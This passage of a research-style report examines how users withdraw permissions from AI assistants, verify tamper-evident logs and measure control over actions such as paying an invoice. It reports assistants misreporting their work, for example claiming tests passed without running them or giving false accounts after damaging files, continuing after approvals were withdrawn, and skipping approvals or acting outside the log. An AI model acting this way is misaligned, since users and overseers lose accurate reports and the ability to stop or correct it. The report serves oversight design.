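Speed, the usual objection to checking every call, is a weak one for assistants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that assistants typically work on longer timescales than automated services that call one another, so they can tolerate the delay. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, built CommitGate, a monitor that checks whether an approval is still valid just before a service acts. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate added less than one millisecond to it compared with a simpler direct check. Even if the whole path counted as checking time, an assistant making 360 calls in an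 hour would spend about 20 seconds of it on checks.

A better objection to checking every call is that the central record may become unreachable. An assistant with a 60-minute token could then keep working for another 30 minutes on average, because the token stays valid until it expires. A withdrawal takes 30 minutes on average to work for the same reason. An assistant that needs a check for every call must either stop at once or continue unchecked. Stopping is right for payments, because the user can pay the invoice by hand. For looking up an exchange rate, a short-lived token is probably good enough.

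In Silverlock, each credential belongs to one task and expires no later than the task does. Renewing the credential can't extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore access that the system has removed. Static API keys, by contrast, are long-lived secrets that give access to whoever holds them. Surapani and colleagues say these keys are revoked manually and irregularly.

### References that stop working

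Capability systems, an older approach to access control, offer another way to revoke a permission. The assistant gets a reference to a resource, and the runtime keeps the table that maps the reference to the resource. When the runtime deletes the entry, every copy of the reference stops working, wherever the assistant has put it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applied this to coding assistants with a program called PORTICO. In the main example, the assistant has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry it over into a second:

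1. At the start, the assistant can use the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for the second file. The task's written rules allow this, so PORTICO issues references for reading and editing it.
3. The assistant makes the change and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO treats the passing tests as the end of that piece of work and cancels the references.
5. The assistant tries an old reference again, and PORTICO refuses it.

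The assistant can't reopen access by arguing for it, because that takes a new event from a trusted source, such as a human approval. For the invoice, the bank's confirmation could serve the same role as the passing tests and close access to the payment tool, so the user wouldn't have to remember to do it.

In the tests, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse access after it had ended. A version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it allowed all ten. Both versions completed the same tasks, so withdrawing access early did not reduce task completion in these tests. Ten attempts is a small number, and the result follows almost directly from the design. The harder part in practice is that someone has to define when each kind of task ends.

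### When the withdrawal and the payment cross

The user may press "cancel" just as the runtime sends the payment. If separate programs handle the cancellation and the payment, the user can revoke the permission after it is checked but before the payment is sent, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem again.

CapLease, the system that counts how often an approval runs, prevents this by recording both events in one ledger. A withdrawal succeeds only while the approval is still "issued", and the payment starts only if the runtime can change the same entry to "prepared", so only one of them can succeed. Xu and colleagues raced the two 50 times for each of 282 actions, both in CapLease and in the ordinary database they compared it with. None of the 28,200 races broke this rule. Like CapLease's other tests, this one mainly confirms that the program follows its design.

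This rule may surprise the user, because money may leave the account after they try to stop a payment. Suppose the runtime has marked the payment as prepared, but the request gets lost on the way to the bank. If the user then presses "cancel", it is too late, and CapLease's usual recovery sends the payment again. The screen should show that the payment may already have started, because "cancelled" would be wrong.

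CommitGate allows withdrawal until a later point. The service that makes the change checks the approval in the same step as the change itself, so a withdrawal can still stop the action while the request is on its way. This works only if the service cooperates. When one party keeps the approvals and another carries out the action, as with an assistant's maker and a bank, the first issues a reservation that covers only that exact action, expires soon and works once. A withdrawal made while the reservation is valid presumably comes too late.

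Notifying the model when a user withdraws a permission is worthwhile, but it can't replace a check by the service. In a study of 18 kinds of task, Santos-Grueiro told five models that they needed a valid approval, then withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. When a notice arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

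A second experiment used OpenHands, a coding assistant that fixes bugs and publishes the result. In twelve cases the owner withdrew approval for publishing to the live system. A service that checked only whether the target had changed still published in all twelve cases, while one that also checked the approval published in none.

### Helpers and scheduled work

Stopping the assistant doesn't necessarily stop what it has set in motion. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why several reassuring signs prove less than they seem to:

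| What the user sees | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| "Task cancelled" | The receiving system accepted the request or tried to follow it | Helpers, queued messages, payments already prepared |
| The program has closed | One program on one computer has ended | Remote tasks, timers, credentials held elsewhere |
| The token is invalid | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens derived from it, work that a service has already accepted |

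All three can be true of the invoice, and a payment can still go through. If the assistant handed the payment to a helper on another server before the user cancelled, the helper can still pay the invoice with its own credential.

OAuth does little to help users take permissions back. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, says OAuth mainly assumes that a user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start. *Authorization revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), another IETF draft, notes that RFC 7009 cancels tokens one at a time, so it can't cancel everything belonging to one agent in a single step. The tokens of sub-agents also stay valid when the agent above them loses its access. Cancelling a whole chain at once would require every issuer to know who passed access to whom.

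Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for stopping everything that depends on one grant. Each grant carries a version number, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the current number. From then on, nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that can act under the grant sets up a barrier that refuses actions under the old number.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its barrier went up and what it passed on to others. A coordinator matches everything sent against what arrived.
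4. The user gets one of three answers: the old permission can no longer cause anything, something is still active, or the outcome is unknown. Silence from a service counts as unknown, however long it lasts.

The second step is necessary because a job that a service has already scheduled needs nothing new from the ledger. In the tests, the scheduled action still ran in two cases with only a cancellation and in one case with only the first step. It did not run in any of the four cases with the barrier, including one after a restart and one in which an outdated process tried to act. These were simulations without real providers, and the procedure requires every service to take part. If a service offers no way to query it, block it or get a final receipt, and its permissions never expire, the answer for that service stays unknown.

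An expiry time is useful even when the user can revoke a permission, because it limits how long a service that doesn't respond can remain a danger. It helps only if the service checks the expiry time when it acts. For example, a bank may check the token when it schedules a transfer for Monday but not check it again on Monday, so the transfer could go through after the token has expired.

Silverlock describes a similar sequence for a company that controls all the parts. When an assistant loses some of its access, every component stops using the old permissions, deletes remembered decisions and confirms that it has done so. The runtime cancels unfinished work or lets it run out, and the network closes open connections or reauthorises them. If any confirmation is missing, the assistant doesn't get the data it was waiting for. This is a design on paper, but it shows how many steps a single withdrawal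 requires when several parts of a system work in parallel.

When a user takes back a permission, it is also a mistake to stop too much. Suppose a helper at the accountant's office works for both the user and a colleague. Shutting it down would needlessly interrupt the colleague's work, but if it keeps running, it may keep using the user's access on the colleague's behalf. Zhu and Wang's procedure lets the helper continue only after the system has moved its work onto a permission from the colleague that is sufficient without the user's.

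### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawing a permission in the middle of a task can leave the task half done. For example, the user might disconnect the mailbox after the assistant has paid the supplier but before it has emailed the receipt to the accountant. The runtime should list the completed steps, because the user now has to reverse them or finish the task.

The assistant's instructions also need to cover what it may still do after a refusal. In the OpenHands tests, the assistants published to a test system after eleven of the twelve refusals. They had separate permission to do this, and their instructions named it as the fallback. Without such an instruction, an assistant might respond to a refusal by pursuing the same goal in a way the user never meant to allow.

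Taking back a permission doesn't undo what the assistant did with it. Getting the 500 dollars back requires a new action, such as asking the bank to recall the transfer, and that action needs permission too. If the assistant has scheduled the payment for Monday and the user disconnects the bank before then, the assistant can no longer cancel the transfer. The user has to cancel it before disconnecting the bank or cancel it directly with the bank.

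Copied data is even harder to take back. PORTICO cancels access to a file but leaves its contents in the conversation, just as emails stay in the prompt after the user disconnects the mailbox. An assistant that can still send messages could pass this data on. Starting a new session and deleting stored notes removes those copies from later prompts, but not from a helper's memory or the accountant's inbox. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee for CommitGate expressly excludes information that has already been disclosed, so the only reliable protection is to limit what the assistant reads.

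### What current systems offer

Researchers have paid much more attention to granting permissions than to withdrawing them. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed in 2026, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, so a user who spots a fake invoice while the assistant is working on it can't revoke the permission until the session ends. Two other systems turn the user's answers into lasting rules and provide no way to prevent or reverse this.

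Commercial assistants generally did better, since most let users edit permissions later. Michael and Roesner tested this by withdrawing each permission, asking for the same task again and checking whether the menus showed the change. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, was the clearest exception. In their tests in May and June 2026, the app gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the old access, but earlier sessions stayed in the history and still had it when the researchers reopened them, even though the app's warning text suggested that the permission would end with the task. The only lasting remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and removing the app.

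The finding concerns folders on a computer and doesn't show how Cowork handles mail or payments. Such products also change quickly. But the problem doesn't seem to be confined to one company. A 2026 study of 18 commercial web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, as Michael and Roesner summarise it, found that options for revoking permissions could be missing or deceptive, and that the permission a user selects on screen can be narrower than the one that takes effect. The user might then remove the narrow permission and leave the broad one in force.

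For a connected account, it is safer to withdraw access at the bank or mail provider as well as in the assistant. The provider issued the access token and can refuse every copy of it, although a service that doesn't check with the provider will still accept the token until it expires.

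## How does the user see what the assistant did?

Before users can recall a payment or withdraw a permission, they have to notice that something is wrong. An assistant can show its work before, during and after an action:

| View | What it shows for the 500-dollar invoice | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, before the action | Payee, account number, amount, fees and date | Refuse or correct the payment |
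| Live indicator, during it | "Payment sent, waiting for the bank" | Stop the steps that haven't started |
| Receipt, after it | The bank's reference number and what changed | Dispute the payment, reverse it or finish the task |

A preview is a prediction, so it can be wrong about anything the bank decides later, such as a fee. A live indicator helps little with a payment that takes two seconds. It is more useful for long jobs, but few people will watch a job from start to finish. In the user study for *Atlas* (2026), an interface for reviewing research done by an assistant, the average run lasted 84 minutes. Someone who was away for that time has to rely on the receipt to learn what the assistant did.

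### Why the assistant's own summary is not evidence

The only receipt many users get is the assistant's closing message, which is just model output.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the runtime's log of tool calls in thousands of recorded coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of its session's actions. Many of these omissions are unavoidable, since a message that covered every action would be as long as the log.

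Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. In one case, the assistant wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. In another, it said it had uploaded its changes when it had only checked their status. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these 99, so the share with support is probably higher among all claims.

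When the work differed from the original plan, the messages also tended to resemble the plan more than the work. If that holds outside coding, an assistant that planned to pay the supplier and email the accountant, but only made the payment, might still report doing both.

Public reports of damaged files support this. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the assistant reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Such reports overrepresent bad cases.

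### A log entry for the payment

A more reliable record takes its facts from the runtime and the bank. For the payment, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Action 5, 10:05 | Runtime |
| Request | "Pay the supplier's invoice and email the receipt to my accountant" | User |
| Proposed call | Pay 500 dollars to the supplier's account, memo "Invoice 1042" | Model |
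| Approval | The user, with a passkey, at 10:00 | User's phone |
| Scope and expiry | This call, once, until 10:10 | Runtime |
| Executed call | Pay 500 dollars to the supplier's account, memo "Invoice 1042" | Runtime |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Bank |
| Change made | 500 dollars left the current account | Bank |
| Way to undo | Ask the bank to recall the transfer, which may fail | Maker of the payment tool |

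The entry records the proposed and executed calls separately so that a reader can see whether they differ. If a rule or an automated reviewer approved the call, the approval field has to show that. Otherwise the user can't distinguish their own decisions from those a product made without their knowledge.

Startari's minimum log covers most of these fields and adds the files touched and web domains contacted, but it has no field for undoing an action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the product's maker should work out in advance whether each kind of action can be reversed, paused or only compensated for. Actions that are harder to repair should have stronger checks before they run.

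A log entry is nearly useless if it leaves out the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a September 2026 IETF draft on the identity of AI agents lists seven minimum fields for a log. They include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so the log could show that the assistant sent an email without showing whether it went to the accountant or a stranger.

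### How a chain of digests reveals an edit

Someone who can change the log can hide a payment. A common defence is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the digest of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier system by Kodathala, the first author of the Agent Step-Up paper, computes the digest of entry number i as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ),

where H is SHA-256, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest and eᵢ is the content of the entry in canonical form. With invented digests, shortened to four characters, the log for the invoice might be:

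| i | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the invoice | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Paid 500 dollars to the supplier | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Emailed the receipt to the accountant | 7be2 | c90f |

Suppose someone changes the amount in entry 2 to 400 dollars. The verification program recomputes the digest, gets 31d8 instead of 7be2, and reports a mismatch. If they also replace the stored digest with 31d8, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 7be2 as the previous digest. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a gap in the numbering.

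If the editor also recomputes entry 3, every link fits, but the chain ends in a different digest, perhaps e517 instead of c90f. Deleting entry 3 doesn't break any link either, because no later entry refers to it. To detect either change, somebody else must have kept a copy of c90f. aiAuthZ makes the latest digest available so that the operator can store it in an outside system that allows additions but no changes. Entries added since the last copy remain unprotected.

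Agent Step-Up, the approval gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, also uses a secret key to compute the digests, so nobody without the key can rebuild the chain. The key has to be stored where the assistant can't read it, such as on the separate machine that runs the gateway. If it were on the user's computer with the assistant, an attacker who took over the assistant could rewrite the log and produce valid digests. Whoever runs the gateway can still rewrite the log this way.

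### What a verified log can leave out

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another log of this type, guarantees the integrity of recorded events but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder.

In a case Zhao constructed, an assistant's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The assistant may have sent the extra email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also cites a test in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log kept by an assistant's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

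A log alone can't prove that the user approved every payment. Suppose the user approved every payment in one history, while in another the assistant also made one unapproved, unrecorded payment. Both histories produce the same log, so a check that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. Better cryptography, such as signing the entries, can't fix this because the missing payment doesn't change any of them.

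A user can show that something went wrong by finding a single transfer the assistant made without a matching approval, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Confirming that nothing went wrong is harder, because it requires a record that the assistant doesn't write and can't bypass.

The user can check payments in the log against their bank statement, which shows any transfers missing from the log and any logged payments that the bank never made. They can check emails against the sent folder, but it is weaker evidence if the assistant has permission to delete messages from it.

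Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the receiving service provide the missing record. The bank would sign a receipt for each call it gets from the assistant, encrypt it so that only the assistant's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner could then look up all the receipts for the assistant's access token, and a hijacked assistant couldn't alter or withhold them. The scheme only helps with services that adopt it. Figuera analyses the design's security and measures the speed of its cryptography.

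### What a signed receipt proves

In Agent Step-Up, the signature that the user's phone produces when approving a payment also serves as a receipt. An accountant or a court could verify the approval with the user's public key, which can't create signatures, so they wouldn't have to trust the company that runs the gateway. By contrast, anyone who can check a log entry protected by a secret key could also have written it, because both require the same key.

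| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's closing message | The model produced this text | Whether anything happened |
| The phone's signature | The user's passkey signed the digest of this payment | Whether the user understood it, and whether the bank paid |
| The bank's confirmation | The bank accepted the payment | Whether the user approved it |

Kodathala and colleagues distinguish proof that a key signed from proof that a person saw the payment. Proving that a person saw it also requires an approval page that shows the payment accurately. Even an accurate page can't prove that the user read it, and anyone else who can unlock the passkey can produce the same signature.

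A confirmation in the assistant's chat is weaker evidence. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, an assistant emails a document to a press address after the chat window records a confirmation under the user's name. The company's separate authorization server has no approval for that email. The chat record shows that somebody or something triggered a confirmation, but not that the user intended to send the document.

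Kodathala and colleagues audited the documentation and code of ten runtimes and concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in their saved state, so anyone who can edit that state can change them.

### Showing changes to files instead of commands

Like an approval request, a log that shows only commands can hide what they do. The entry `make package` doesn't reveal that the command deleted a folder. YoloFS, the file layer that Zhong and colleagues built, records the effects:

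1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, it saves a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the assistant can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them.
4. At the end, the user sees the overall changes along with any blocked attempts to open files, and accepts or discards the changes. The assistant can't accept its own work.

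Programmers already use version control systems such as Git to compare and restore files. But these systems track only selected files in a project and skip those the user has told them to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. An assistant can also delete the history.

In the test with 11 hidden-damage tasks, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, the original files were safe in all 11. In one task, a packaging command deleted the source folder. Claude saw the deletions in the list of effects, went back to the previous snapshot and traced the cause through the scripts.

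Even when an action's effects are known, it may not be clear whether the user wants them. In another task, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. Claude saw the change and accepted it as a normal part of the installation. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unusual changes were easier to spot than they would be among hundreds of files.

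YoloFS can't hold back a bank transfer or make an assistant forget a password it has read. For payments, the closest equivalent is a preview built from the exact tool call.

### What users need when they aren't watching

An assistant is more useful when it needs less supervision, but a user who supervises it less depends more on records of its actions and checks on them. Shi and DiFranzo call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". If a detailed log arrives only after a payment has gone through, the user can use it to find a mistake but not to prevent one.

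They propose seven questions about any action with consequences:

- Who permitted it, within what limits and until when?
- Which tool call made the change?
- What evidence connects the request to the result?
- Where could someone still have stopped it?
- Who or what checked it, using which evidence?
- How can someone repair the effect?
- How can an affected person challenge it?

The log entry for the invoice covers most of these, but it lacks an independent check and a way to challenge the payment. The user could check the payment against the original invoice instead of the assistant's summary. Being able to challenge an action matters most to people who never used the assistant. If the assistant emails someone else's receipt to the accountant, the receipt's owner needs a reference number for the action and someone responsible to contact.

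Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about assistants. Forty clearly described the tools, and 37 clearly described the record of actions. Only six clearly described a check before the action, four an independent check of the result, two a way to recover, and one a way to challenge an action. One person classified the documents, and the sample favored detailed ones, so the counts measure what these sources explain rather than what products contain.

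They recommend different views of the same record for different people. The user would see the consequential steps and what can still change, a developer would see the full sequence, and an affected person would see only the action that concerns them. A short view for users seems necessary, since the research runs in the Atlas study produced an average of 170 artifacts each, including retrieved literature.

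Better displays can help people who are already checking what an assistant did. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long runs, eight participants were 93% accurate when answering questions about an assistant's actions, compared with 80% when using an existing dashboard. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, summarising three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, report that people found basic action logs cumbersome to check, and that an interface designed for finding errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, 17 developers described spot checks rather than full reviews.

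These findings come from developers and from participants asked to inspect a run. They don't show which activity records consumer assistants offer, or how many people open them after an assistant pays a bill. The record may also be hard to find. Michael and Roesner's evidence that Claude had skipped an approval request was in the browser's log, where few users would think to look.

### Keeping a record without keeping everything

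A log that copies everything the assistant reads duplicates the user's mailbox, possibly with weaker protection. For the invoice, the log needs the payee, the amount and a digest of the attachment, but not the other messages the search returned. Shi and DiFranzo list excessive logging as a risk in itself and recommend limits on what the log collects, who can read it and how long it is kept.

Startari suggests keeping detailed logs for 30 to 90 days and short summaries for a year, but 30 days could be too short if nobody notices a wrong payment until the accountant closes the books for the year. Shi and DiFranzo would set the period by type of action, so the record of a payment could be kept longer than the record of a mailbox search. They would also preserve the relevant entries once a dispute begins.

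Deleting an old entry would normally break a hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by encrypting the content and chaining only its digest and the decision. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content and records the erasure in a new entry. The chain can still be verified, and the log still proves that a decision was made and what its outcome was. Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts the content, and lets the owner disclose one event without revealing the others.

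Encryption and redaction both leave traces. A record that an assistant contacted a clinic on a certain day can be sensitive even if the message is gone. A plain digest can also reveal short, predictable content. Someone who suspects a payment of a round amount can compute the digest for each likely amount and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the content before computing the digest prevents this, as long as the system deletes that value along with the content.

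### Measuring control

Startari proposes three measures that a user could calculate from the log.

The false action rate counts attempted actions that would have broken the user's policy, with a target near zero. It catches a mistake only if the policy forbids it. If the policy allows any payment under 1,000 dollars, sending 500 dollars to the wrong supplier doesn't count, and loosening the policy lowers the rate. Violations should be reported relative to total calls, because five in 50 calls are worse than five in 5,000. Attempts that the runtime refused should be counted separately from those that went through, since a refused payment moves no money.

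Approval latency is the time from a proposal to the user's approval. Startari wants to reduce it without removing checks, but a two-second approval could mean that the card was clear or that the user didn't read it, and an hour's delay could mean that the user was away. The measure also omits requests that the user refused or never answered. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an action's history on a card decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, so speed alone isn't a warning sign. A more direct test would occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a bad request and count how often the user refuses it.

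Audit completeness is the percentage of sessions with a usable log and a summary before the action, with a target of 100. Because it counts sessions rather than actions, a session can pass when its log covers only 19 of 20 actions, even if the missing one is an unapproved payment. Comparing the log with the bank's records would reveal the missing payment. If the bank lists 40 transfers by the assistant and the log includes 38 of them, coverage is 95%, and the user has two transfers to investigate. But the bank can produce that list only if the assistant has its own credential. If the assistant logs in as the user, the statement mixes its transfers with the user's.
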